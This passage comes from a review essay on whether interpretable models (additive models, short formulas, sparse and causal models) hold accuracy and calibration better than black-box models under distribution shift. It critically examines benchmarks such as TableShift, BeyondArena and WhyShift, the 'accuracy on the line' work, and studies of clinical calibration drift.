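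A network can have the same kind of advantage if its units suit the problem. Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with units that square their input. Two-layer networks then extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not, because stacking squaring units produces higher powers.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalizes outside its training data only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Their example is also $x^2$. A network of ten ReLU units, trained on $x$ between −1 and 4, was wrong by up to 0.27 even inside that range, because its output consists of straight pieces, which can meet a curve only at isolated points. With twelve units, increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data helped training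 place the breakpoints better, but the network still approximated the curve with straight pieces.

This criterion seems correct as a condition for being exactly right at any distance, but it is too strict for choosing a model, because someone who needs predictions only a little way outside the data can accept an approximation. On $x^2$ between 1 and 2, the best line and the straight continuation at the final slope both fail the criterion, yet one has almost seven times the other's error. The proofs also concern ReLU units, and networks with other units can behave unexpectedly. Many use a smoother unit called GELU, which levels off on one side and rises on the other. Rocha and colleagues found that the error of a network of such units grew on both sides, although the unit's shape might suggest that the network would level off on one.

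A smooth model can extrapolate better than a ReLU network without being any easier to read. Arzani, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models*, trained a ReLU network and a Gaussian process on 120 points from a wavy curve, with $x$ between −0.2 and 0.5, and then examined their predictions from −1 to 1. Outside the training range, the network's predictions followed a nearly straight line, and changing its number of units changed only the slope. The Gaussian process, which predicts from a smooth weighted combination of the training points, followed the wave a little further. Arzani and colleagues call it the more interpretable of the two, but its formula draws on all 120 points, which nobody could follow by reading. The example is therefore better evidence that smoothness helps extrapolation than that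 readability does.

Arzani and colleagues' own method is closer to a readable model. It adds up a small number of integral terms, which a sparse regression picks from a library of 58 to 2,162 candidates. They report that it can improve out-of-distribution accuracy in problems from solid mechanics, fluid mechanics and transport. They chose the candidates, so some of the improvement may come from what they already knew about suitable shapes.

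### Gaps inside the training data

Training data can also have a gap in the middle. Suppose again that $y=x^2$, with training cases between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, and new cases between 1 and 2. A finely divided tree predicts about 1 in the first half of the gap and about 4 in the second, for an error of 0.78. The best single line through all the training data has a larger error, 1.01. A line segment connecting the points on the curve at the two edges of the gap has an error of only 0.03. Splines, which are curves made of short pieces joined at points called knots, can fill a gap in roughly this way, and so can many neural networks.

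With several inputs, the training data can cover every value of each input but miss some combinations. Suppose hospital stays average 3 days for young patients without an infection, 5 days for old patients without one, and 6 days for young patients with one. The records contain no old patients with an infection. An additive model adds two days for age and three for infection, so it predicts 8 days for them. A tree that splits on age first groups them with the other old patients and predicts 5. If the two effects do add up, the additive model is right and the tree's prediction is three days too short. If infection lengthens old patients' stays by only one day, the true average is 6, so the tree is off by one day and the additive model by two.

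Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues use a more general form of this argument in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). A region may contain no training cases even though the training data cover its values of each feature, or each pair of features, separately. An additive model works with one or two features at a time, so it is more likely to have learned what it needs to predict there.

The test of this idea compared an additive model with LightGBM, widely used software for gradient-boosted trees. The additive model contains a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair of features. It builds each curve from splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots, so it can represent both broad trends and fine detail. It ranked 11th of 29 methods on 100 regression datasets with no deliberate shift, so it was competitive on ordinary data.

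For the shifted tests, Dimitriadis and colleagues took regression datasets with only numerical inputs and cut regions out of the interior of each. A search algorithm moved and reshaped the region to make its cases as hard as possible to predict from the rest. It judged difficulty with one of two simple methods: nearest neighbours, which averages the outcomes of the most similar training cases, or support vector regression, which fits a smooth function. This produced 40 datasets with difficult holes. The researchers then removed datasets on which both models failed in the hole, datasets on which both still did very well there, and datasets that neither model could learn in the first place. They compared the models on the remaining 22.

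The additive model had the smaller drop in $R^2$ on 18 of the 22 datasets. On average its drop was smaller by 0.247 (95% interval 0.048 to 0.488), but two datasets, on laptop prices and US Treasury securities, account for much of this difference. Without them the average is about 0.10, and the median over all 22 is about 0.12. The typical advantage is therefore smaller than 0.247, though fairly consistent. If each model were equally likely to have the smaller drop on any dataset, the additive model would have it on 18 or more of the 22 about once in 460 tries. This calculation probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the datasets as independent and several of them are about house prices.

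The statistical test concerns the drop, but the supplement also gives the levels:

| | Ordinary test | Test in the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, median $R^2$ | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LightGBM, median $R^2$ | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Datasets on which the additive model is more accurate | 15 of 22 | 16 of 22 |

So the additive model was usually more accurate in absolute terms as well. But it had also been more accurate on most of these datasets before a region was removed from the training data. The shift changed which model was better on only three of the 22 datasets, with the additive model overtaking LightGBM on two and falling behind on one. Choosing the model with the better ordinary test score would have been correct on the other 19.

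The choice of datasets matters more than the two outliers do. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed some datasets because both models failed on them, including two that record the activity of computer processors. In the holes in these two datasets, LightGBM had an $R^2$ of about −5.5 on each, while the additive model had −111 on one and −232 on the other. An $R^2$ of −232 means the squared error was 233 times that of always predicting the region's average. Putting these two datasets back would turn the additive model's average advantage of 0.25 into an average disadvantage of about 14.

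There is a reasonable case for removing datasets on which both models scored below zero, since nobody would use either model there. But the rule depends on the shifted results themselves, and it hides how much further wrong a smooth model can go than a tree. A single tree never predicts outside the range of its training outcomes, and boosted trees seldom go far beyond it, but a spline surface has no such limit. The rule should also have removed the laptop dataset, which contributes the largest single difference, because both models scored below zero on it according to the scores in the supplement. Those scores don't quite match the published drops, which may explain the discrepancy. Over all 40 datasets, the additive model was more accurate in the hole on 22 and LightGBM on 18.

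The way Dimitriadis and colleagues chose the holes may also have favoured the additive model. Nearest neighbours fills a hole by copying outcomes from its edge, much as a tree does, so searching for regions where nearest neighbours fails could easily find regions where trees fail too. The researchers thought nearest neighbours would bias the comparison less than the support vector method, and used it where they could. The additive model was more accurate on 13 of the 16 datasets whose holes were chosen with nearest neighbours, but on only 3 of the other 6. This is consistent with a bias against trees, but six datasets are too few to settle the question, and the additive model still had the smaller drop in accuracy on five of them.

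The advantage, if it is real, could come from smoothness or from additivity, and the experiment cannot tell which because it compares against only LightGBM. Two more models would help separate these explanations. One is an additive model built from small trees, which would not be smooth, and the other is a Gaussian process with unrestricted interactions, which would be smooth but not additive. If the Gaussian process did just as well in the regions without training data, the advantage would not depend on readability.

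A person probably could not read this additive model either, because it has a surface for every pair of features. A version with only curves would be far easier to follow, but Dimitriadis and colleagues found it less accurate in ordinary tests and did not test it on the holes. The plots do help a reader see which parts of a curve or surface cover regions with no training data, because they mark where the training cases lie. In a dataset on football players, for instance, one surface bends sharply in a region with no players.

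### Formulas with a single input

In an earlier test of extrapolation, linear models predicted almost as well as black boxes, though with help. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, used nine scientific datasets, on subjects such as the melting points of compounds, the strength of concrete and the weight of fish. They sorted each dataset into clusters of similar cases and held out whole clusters for testing. For comparison, they also ran ordinary tests on randomly chosen cases.

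The linear models had one input each, but it was an elaborate one. A program raised the original inputs to various powers or took their logarithms, multiplied between two and five of the results together, and repeated this 500,000 times. It kept the product that correlated best with the outcome in a separate validation set. For concrete, one of the best was

$$\frac{\text{cement}^{1/2}\cdot\text{age}^{1/4}}{\text{fine aggregate}^{1/2}\cdot\text{water}^{3/2}}$$

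The researchers then fitted a straight line to this single quantity. The black boxes, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network, used all the original inputs.

Muckley and colleagues divided each model's typical error by the standard deviation of the test outcomes, so a score of 0 is perfect and a score of 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average.

| | One-input lines | Black boxes | Share of tests won by the lines |
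|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases held out | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

The linear models had twice the black-box models' error on random cases but only about 5% more on new clusters. Their $R^2$ fell from about 0.55 to 0.34, while that of the black-box models fell from about 0.89 to 0.41. The gap narrowed mainly because the black-box models got so much worse, though they still predicted slightly better than the linear models on new clusters. Neither kind of model was much use on a typical new cluster, with errors of around 0.8.

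The comparison was uneven in two ways that probably helped the lines. First, the program chose the input that best fit the validation set, which in the extrapolation tests consisted of other held-out clusters. The lines therefore benefited from known outcomes in a second region, while the black boxes were trained only on the training clusters. When Muckley and colleagues gave the black boxes the engineered input too, the black boxes' extrapolation improved or stayed the same in most cases. Second, the researchers kept the black boxes on their software's default settings because tuning for ordinary accuracy can harm extrapolation. That reason is fair, but they could have tuned the black boxes on the same validation clusters used to choose the input.

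In later work, Arzani and colleagues cite the 5% and 40% figures as the performance of a simple linear regression, without mentioning the search for an input. But the search determined the shape of the lines. A straight line in $x^2$ is a quadratic in $x$, and it would have no error in the example at the start of this section. The lines almost always predicted better on two datasets, fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, where the search found inputs with an almost linear relation to the outcome.

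The fish dataset also counts against the strict criterion of Rocha and colleagues. The best input for predicting fish weight is the product of the logarithm of a fish's width, the square of its length and another factor. Weight surely does not depend physically on the logarithm of width, but formulas of this kind still worked on clusters of fish that the lines had not been fitted to. Evidently, a formula can misrepresent the mechanism and still approximate the relationship closely enough to predict outside the training data.

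### Differences among interpretable models

Interpretable models extrapolate so differently that treating them as one group can mislead. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared nine regression and seven classification methods on 216 datasets, with and without a shift. They included no black-box models, so their results show how the ranking among interpretable models changes, but not whether these models hold up better than black boxes.

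For the 137 regression datasets, the shifted test held out each quarter of the range of outcomes in turn. For example, a model might train on the cheapest three quarters of houses and then predict the prices of the most expensive quarter.

The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from small trees, did best on ordinary tests. The next best were symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), an additive model built from small neural networks, and polynomial regression with a penalty that removes weak terms. Under the shift, the two additive models and symbolic regression stayed on top, while polynomial regression and decision trees fell in the ranking. LASSO, a linear regression with the same kind of penalty, held up better than those two. Billa and colleagues still place it well below the leaders, so it is another simple model with good stability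 but lower accuracy.

It makes sense that the trees fell, because a tree predicts averages of training outcomes. When the most expensive houses are missing from the training data, all its predictions are below every price in the test. An additive model can predict higher prices because it sums several effects, just as it could predict a stay of 8 days when the longest average in the records was 6. Polynomials have the opposite weakness, since a squared or cubed term that fits well within the range of the training data can bend sharply away from the true values outside it, as the quadratic did on $\sqrt{x}$.

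However, choosing cases by their outcome not only leaves a region uncovered but also distorts the relation between inputs and outcome in the data that remain. A large house stays in the training set only if it was unusually cheap for its size, so even a model with the right shape will underestimate how much size adds to the price. A regularized linear model might rank better under this distortion than when only the inputs move outside the training range. For the 79 classification datasets, Billa and colleagues changed how common the outcome was by up to a factor of two. This form of label shift leaves no part of the input range empty, and the methods' results overlapped too much to rank them clearly.

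Billa and colleagues also tried to use properties of a dataset, such as its size and how close to linear it was, to predict which of two regression methods would do better on it. This worked well for most pairs of methods on ordinary tests. It worked less well under the shift, where the choice between linear and additive models became particularly hard to predict. These properties of the training data are therefore of limited help in deciding whether to allow curves in a readable model.

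## Do simple models lose less accuracy on benchmarks of real shifts?

In most of the extrapolation tests, researchers created the shift by cutting regions out of a dataset or holding back a range of outcomes. Other benchmarks use real shifts, training a model on one population and testing it on another from a later year, a different school or a different part of the country. These benchmarks are closer to what a hospital faces when it adopts a score developed elsewhere, but few include an interpretable model.

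### The newest comparisons

*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets selected by hand from 1,128. Some datasets have a random split into training and test cases. Others have a temporal split, in which every test case is later than the training cases, or a grouped split, in which the test cases come from hospitals, countries or customers that are not in the training data. The paper compares linear or logistic regression with ten black boxes, namely five tree ensembles, two neural networks and three tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many other tables. It takes a new table's training cases as part of its input and predicts from them without further training.

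The foundation models did best on small datasets and random splits, but tuned tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks overtook them on grouped splits. Only a grouped split and a size above 100,000 rows were significantly associated with the best foundation model's rank. Temporal splits were not, after adjusting for size. Moving to new groups therefore changed which kind of black-box model did best, but the linear model still did not come first.

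BeyondArena summarizes results mainly as Elo ratings, which are based on how often each model beats each other model. These ratings measure neither a model's accuracy nor how much it drops, since a model's rating can rise while its accuracy falls if its rivals' accuracy falls further. But the ratings do show how much the ranking of models depends on the test. For two grouped datasets, the researchers also ranked the models on a random split. The Kendall correlation between the grouped and random rankings was 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other. Ignoring ties, this means that about a quarter of all pairs of models switched order on the first dataset and a fifth on the second. The researchers picked these two datasets as examples, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

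*Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) compares models on TabReD, a benchmark with temporal splits. The baselines include a linear model, but among the models that don't adjust for time, the paper highlights the ensembles' strong performance. Most of the neural networks improved when given the date as an extra input. Neither comparison includes an additive model, which was the strongest kind of interpretable model in the tests of extrapolation.

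### Accuracy before and after the shift in TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) reports every method's accuracy before and after the shift, so readers can see both how much accuracy each method loses and how accurate it is afterward. TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, built from American surveys, hospital records, loan files and students' answers. In the diabetes task, models train on data from white non-Hispanic people and are tested on everyone else. In the voting task, they train on data from the rest of the country and are tested on the southern states.

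TableShift includes only tasks on which well-tuned boosted trees had a statistically significant change in accuracy. Where several splits seemed plausible, it uses the one that lowered the trees' accuracy most. Its drops are therefore probably larger than those after a typical shift, and comparing boosted trees with a linear model on these splits would have been somewhat unfair to the trees.

TableShift doesn't include that comparison, because none of the 19 methods it tests is readable. Four are standard black boxes (three kinds of boosted trees and a plain neural network), five are neural networks designed for tables, and ten are training methods meant to withstand shifts. However, the published outcome frequencies are enough to calculate the accuracy of the simplest possible readable model, a rule that always predicts whichever outcome was more common in the training population. The table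 compares this rule with CatBoost, the boosted-tree program that did best overall.

| Task | Population after the shift | Accuracy of the constant rule | Accuracy of CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer (ASSISTments) | Other schools | 69.5% → 43.7% | 94.3% → 58.4% |
| Public health insurance | People with disabilities | 77.6% → 36.4% | 81.4% → 69.0% |
| Hypertension | Overweight or obese people | 59.8% → 41.6% | 67.0% → 59.9% |
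| Income | New England | 67.9% → 60.2% | 83.2% → 81.4% |
| Death in intensive care | Another type of insurance | 91.5% → 87.6% | 93.4% → 89.2% |
| Sepsis | A different length of stay | 98.8% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% |
| Average of all 15 tasks | | 79.2% → 66.8% | 85.2% → 77.7% |

The constant rule lost 12.4 percentage points on average and CatBoost lost 7.5. CatBoost had the smaller drop on 11 of the 15 tasks and the larger drop on two, and the drops were equal on the other two. Extreme simplicity therefore does not guarantee a small drop. But the rule was bound to lose accuracy, because in all 15 tasks the outcome that was more common in training became less common after the shift. If that outcome had become more common, the rule's accuracy would have risen, as it did for the model that predicts "no sepsis" for everyone. A scoring system or an additive model could behave differently.

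Some of the tasks don't help to compare models. On sepsis, 11 of the 12 methods tested had the same accuracy as the constant rule, which ignores every input, both before and after the shift. On childhood lead poisoning, all 12 did. For these methods, the drop in accuracy measures only how much more common the outcome became.

In one of the main findings, Gardner and colleagues could explain 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy using only in-distribution accuracy and the change in how common the outcome was. Some of that relation is arithmetic, since accuracy depends directly on how common the outcomes are. Using a measure such as the AUC would have removed much of this effect.

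### Accuracy on the line

Across all the tasks and methods in TableShift, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Part of this correlation comes from pooling the tasks, because a task that is easy in one population tends to be easy in the other. A better test compares models on the same task. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) did this for image classification and a few related problems, with more than 3,000 trained models.

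They plotted each model's accuracy on the original test data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line of the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit function, turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, which stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a newer collection called CIFAR-10.2, the line had an $R^2$ of 0.997.

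The models ranged from deep neural networks to older, simpler methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. The simple models fell on the same line as the deep networks. Training a model on fewer images or for less time moved it along the line but not off it.

A shared line does not mean equal drops. Take $a=0.7$ and $b=0$, which fit one of the researchers' simulations:

| Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift | Drop in points |
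|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 3.0 |
| 70% | 64.3% | 5.7 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 |

The model that starts at 60% has the smallest drop because it is close to guessing and has little accuracy to lose. Similarly, a simple model that starts at 70% will lose less than a black box that starts at 90%, even though both drop by exactly the amount the line predicts.

Effective robustness corrects for this. It is a model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus the value that the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy:

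$$\text{ER}(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))+b\big)$$

All four models in the table have an effective robustness of zero. On the shifts where the linear trend held, the simple image classifiers also fell roughly on the line, so their simplicity gave them no protection beyond what their accuracy implied. This result is evidence about simplicity more than about readability, because a logistic regression on an image has a weight for every pixel, and these classifiers were not readable in any useful sense.

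A model with high effective robustness can also be the wrong choice. In the earlier imaginary example, a points system goes from 78% to 75% accuracy at a new hospital, while a black box goes from 90% to 80%. Suppose the line passes through the black box and predicts that a model with 50% accuracy stays at 50%. The line then predicts 69.4% for the points system, so its effective robustness is nearly six points. The black box is still five points more accurate at the new hospital.

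### Why simple and complicated models might share a line

Miller and colleagues proved that a line should appear in a simplified setting with two equally common classes. The inputs in each class are normally distributed around that class's mean, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies the distance between the means by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$. It also moves the means by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction that has nothing to do with the model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any linear classifier then satisfies

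$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. With many inputs, a random movement is unlikely to line up with the direction that the classifier relies on, so it does little harm. In simulations, nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method fell on the same line, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

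The theorem's bound is wider for models with few inputs, such as short clinical scores. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, while a short score might have five, so the bound is about 25 times wider for the score, all else being equal. The theorem therefore allows models with few inputs to fall far above or below the line, and it would be risky to assume that the pattern from images carries over to tabular hospital data.

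### Apparent robustness from missing tasks

TableShift shows how easily an average can suggest effective robustness. Gardner and colleagues compared methods on the ten tasks that have several training populations. They concluded that the methods designed for shifts tended to reduce the drop, but by lowering in-distribution accuracy rather than raising out-of-distribution accuracy. However, eight of the ten methods designed for shifts were impractical to train on ASSISTments, and their averages leave that task out. The averages for the other methods include it, and those methods lost between 34 and 38 points on it.

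The result was different on the nine remaining tasks. Of the 17 methods with published scores on all nine, CatBoost, a black box, was the most accurate both before and after the shift, and it also had the smallest drop. Its average accuracy fell 3.5 points, from 85.3% to 81.8%. The eight special methods all averaged 79.2% or less after the shift and lost at least 4.1 points.

### When the line breaks or reverses

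On some shifts, in-distribution accuracy is very little help in choosing a model. One dataset that Miller and colleagues tested contains tissue images from breast-cancer patients, and its shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the original hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on images from the new one. The variation remained after the researchers averaged the results for each kind of model over ten training runs. If a readable model were a few points less accurate at the original hospitals, nobody could infer that it would also be less accurate at the new one.

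How well the line fits also depends on the type of shift. When the researchers added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, the $R^2$ of the line was only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, it was 0.93. Their theory predicts this difference, because the line depends on the spread of the inputs changing by the same proportion in every direction. The theory also implies that ridge regularization produces effective robustness when independent noise disrupts the linear relationship. A form of simplicity helps in this setting, but the benefit comes from keeping weights small, which doesn't make a model with thousands of weights easier to read.

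Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, found cases in which the line slopes downwards. They pruned neural networks by removing between 50% and 95% of the connections, and tested three families of pruning methods on three network designs. On a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, the line's average slope was between 0.79 and 0.90 for each family, so networks that were more accurate on the original images were also more accurate on the new ones. On noisy images, one family had an average slope of −1.16. Networks in that family that were more accurate on clean images tended to be less accurate on noisy ones, though the fit was loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.47.

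Pruning sometimes gave a network effective robustness, but whether it helped or harmed depended on the network design and the pruning method. The other known sources of effective robustness are training on altered images that resemble the expected shift and pre-training on larger and more varied data. Pruned networks still have far too many connections for a person to follow, even though they are sparse in a sense.

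### Covariate and conditional shift in real tables

In theory, a flexible model with enough data should do better than a linear model if only the patients change, but the linear model may do better if the relation between inputs and outcome changes enough. So it matters which kind of shift is more common in practice.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a benchmark called WhyShift to examine 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets. They found that conditional shift was the main problem in about 80% of 169 pairs of training and target populations. They argue that earlier benchmarks had implicitly concentrated on covariate shift.

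Comparing the imported model with the best model that could be trained on the target population can help distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in their relation to the outcome. If only the frequency of different inputs has changed and the imported model is flexible enough, both models should perform about equally well. If the locally trained model does much better, that suggests the relation has changed, although it could also mean that the original training data contained few cases like the new ones.

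In WhyShift, models' performance on the training population correlated with their performance on the target population only where covariate shift dominated. The linear relationship did not hold under strong conditional shift, which is consistent with the theory. A simple model therefore has a chance of overtaking a more complex one under conditional shift, the most common kind. This makes the ranking on the training population less dependable, but it does not show that simple models usually become more accurate than complex ones after a shift.

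TableShift seems to suggest the opposite. Gardner and colleagues suggested, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift might explain most of the accuracy drops that changes in outcome frequency did not explain. Their measure of conditional shift cannot support that suggestion. It passes inputs from both populations through a network trained on the first and compares the network's internal values. Because it never uses the second population's outcomes, it cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, which may be why its correlation with their measure of covariate shift was 0.99.

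A later version of the WhyShift paper, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reports that algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, and that their performance varied with the type of shift. The choice of underlying model, such as boosted trees, and its tuning mattered more than the settings meant to provide robustness. If the class of model matters that much, the lack of additive models and short scores in these benchmarks is a serious gap.

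### Models restricted to causes

People often propose sparse models that keep only features that cause the outcome for use in new places. They argue that a cause should still predict the outcome there, whereas a mere correlate may not. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift.

For each task, they used existing research to pick the features that almost certainly affect the outcome and are unlikely to be affected by it. This left 4 of 25 features for diabetes, 5 of 40 for sepsis and 5 of 7,491 for death in intensive care. They also made a broader selection of "arguably causal" features. They then trained boosted trees, neural networks and other black boxes on each selection and on all the features.

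Models with all the features had higher accuracy both before and after the shift on every task, up to statistical error. Accuracy dropped at least as much for the causal models. The broader selection of features did better than the narrow one, which suggests that each cut in features lowered accuracy without making it more stable.

The theory behind causal features promises something narrower than people tend to assume. Under its assumptions, a model built on causes has the smallest possible error in the worst case, where the other features may change by any amount. For example, suppose that a disease score $Y$ equals a known cause $C$ plus noise with variance 1, and that a symptom $S$ equals $Y$ plus separate noise, also with variance 1. Predicting from $C$ alone gives a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both is $C+\tfrac12(S-C)$, which has an error of ½. Now suppose that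 a new hospital's equipment reads the symptom too high by $\delta$. The errors there are

$$\text{cause only: } 1, \qquad \text{cause and symptom: } \tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta^2}{4}$$

At $\delta=1$, the causal model's error is unchanged, while the other model's has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. The other model remains better until $\delta$ exceeds about 1.4. Nastl and Hardt ran similar simulations and also found that the causal features were the better choice only under a strong shift.

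The causal model in the example loses no accuracy, but the causal models on real data lost at least as much as the others, probably because the assumptions fail. The data may lack some of the causes, or the effect of a cause may differ between populations. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) supports the second explanation, because it found that several causal features were related to the outcome differently after the shift. It also points out that many non-causal features were stable, which would explain why models that used them did better. It criticizes Nastl and Hardt for selecting the causal features without first checking that they were stable.

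That criticism is fair as a point about causal theory, but knowing which features are causes still does not tell someone editing a readable model which ones to keep. A cause's weight may not hold elsewhere, and features that are clearly not causes can be useful. Nastl and Hardt found that adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy after the shift. For diabetes, these effects include high blood pressure and heart disease. Removing every effect from a sepsis score would mean deleting lactate, which rises because of the illness but was the only sign that worked in every service of the hospital described earlier.

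## What happens when medical and ecological models move to new sites or later years?

Hospitals have used short risk scores since the early 1980s, so medical researchers who test a flexible model often have a readable one to compare it with. Most benchmarks don't include a readable model like this. Ecologists make a similar comparison when they model where a species lives in one region and apply the model in another.

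### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Medical studies usually report discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients, as measured by the AUC. Fewer report calibration, which a model can lose while keeping its discrimination. In the invented example below, a model sorts patients into three groups. In a later year, a pure label shift makes the outcome half as common.

| Group | Predicted risk | Observed risk, first year | Observed risk, later year |
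|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 4% | 1.9% |
| Medium | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| High | 25% | 25% | 13.6% |
| AUC | | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The model ranks patients exactly as well as before, but a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% now treats people whose real risk is below 14%. Lowering the model's constant by 0.75 would correct all three predictions. The same correction works for a black box, since it needs only the predicted risks.

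Other losses of calibration need a second number. Let $\hat p$ be a predicted risk and $p$ the actual risk among patients who receive that prediction. Researchers fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

and call $b$ the calibration slope. A perfectly calibrated model has $a=0$ and $b=1$. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients of whom only 75% have the outcome.

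In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a random forest predicted which thyroid cancers would resist treatment with radioactive iodine. At another centre, its AUC was still close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304. With that slope and an intercept of $a=0$, predictions of 10% and 90% would correspond to real risks of 34% and 66%. Only 61 cases occurred for every 100 the forest predicted.

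Overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training cases, can produce a calibration slope below 1 even on new patients from the same source. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a model on 152 later patients and found an AUC of 0.88 but a slope of 0.58. Neither the outcome nor any of the six inputs differed significantly from the original data. The low slope may therefore reflect overfitting, or the relation between the inputs and the outcome may have changed.

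### Calibration over several years

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, tested whether some kinds of model stay calibrated longer than others. They built seven models, including regressions, a random forest and a neural network, to predict kidney injury that began in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

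All seven models kept their discrimination but came to overpredict kidney injury. The regressions' overprediction grew over the years, while that of the random forest and the neural network stayed small and stable. Those two also remained well calibrated across risk ranges that covered more of the admissions.

As kidney injury became less common over the period, overprediction grew, much as in the invented example. But a fall in frequency alone would affect all well-calibrated models in much the same way. The differences between methods coincided with conditional shift. Linear models should have their best chance of holding up better than black boxes under that kind of shift, but here the regressions lost more calibration than the two black boxes.

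In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) used a similar design for death within 30 days. They built models on 2006 admissions and tested them on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), covers both outcomes and found less drift overall in the random forests and neural networks than in the regressions. However, one regression for mortality drifted about as little as the random forest. It had an L2 penalty, which normally leaves every input in the model.

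For mortality, the thesis links the drift to changes in the mix of patients, and it found the random forest, the neural network and the L2-penalized regression less susceptible to those changes. This partly fits the theory that a misspecified model should do worse under covariate shift. But misspecification can't be the whole explanation, because the L2-penalized regression is as linear as an ordinary one. Another possible explanation is that an L2 penalty spreads weight across inputs that carry similar information, so a change in any one of them matters less. Random forests tend to do something similar. Neither abstract offers this explanation, and it would need a direct test. If it is right, it counts against very sparse models, which keep one of several similar inputs and discard the rest.

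Evidence from later years is mixed. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a hospital readmission study by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 1 on later patients, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. The regression was only slightly better calibrated, since at a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of $a=0$, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to a real risk of about 88%. The review is also not fully reliable on calibration. It attributes a random forest's slope of 1.412 in another study to overfitting, but overfitting makes predictions too extreme, which pushes the slope below 1.

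Simple clinical scores also drift. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death soon after heart surgery and lost calibration as patients' demographics changed. It adds that using a model can change the relation between inputs and outcome. If doctors successfully treat the patients whom a score flags, fewer patients with the same warning signs will have bad outcomes.

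Changes in record-keeping may matter more than changes in patients. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems after hospitals began using them, and found that calibration worsened earlier and more than discrimination. The decline was more strongly associated with missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which features were available than with demographics or the frequency of the outcome. A sparse model has fewer inputs that can go missing, but each one matters more to its predictions. *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models* applied models for death after hip-fracture surgery to data from 2018 to 2020, when two of the original 45 inputs were no longer available. The researchers could drop them because they ranked 34th and 45th in importance, but a five-input score might be unusable after losing one input.

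A model can lose some calibration without becoming less useful for making decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found stable AUCs in models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. The sepsis and delirium models lost some calibration, but this did not affect their usefulness in a decision curve analysis, which weighs correct alerts against false ones at different risk thresholds.

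### Simple and flexible models on the same patients

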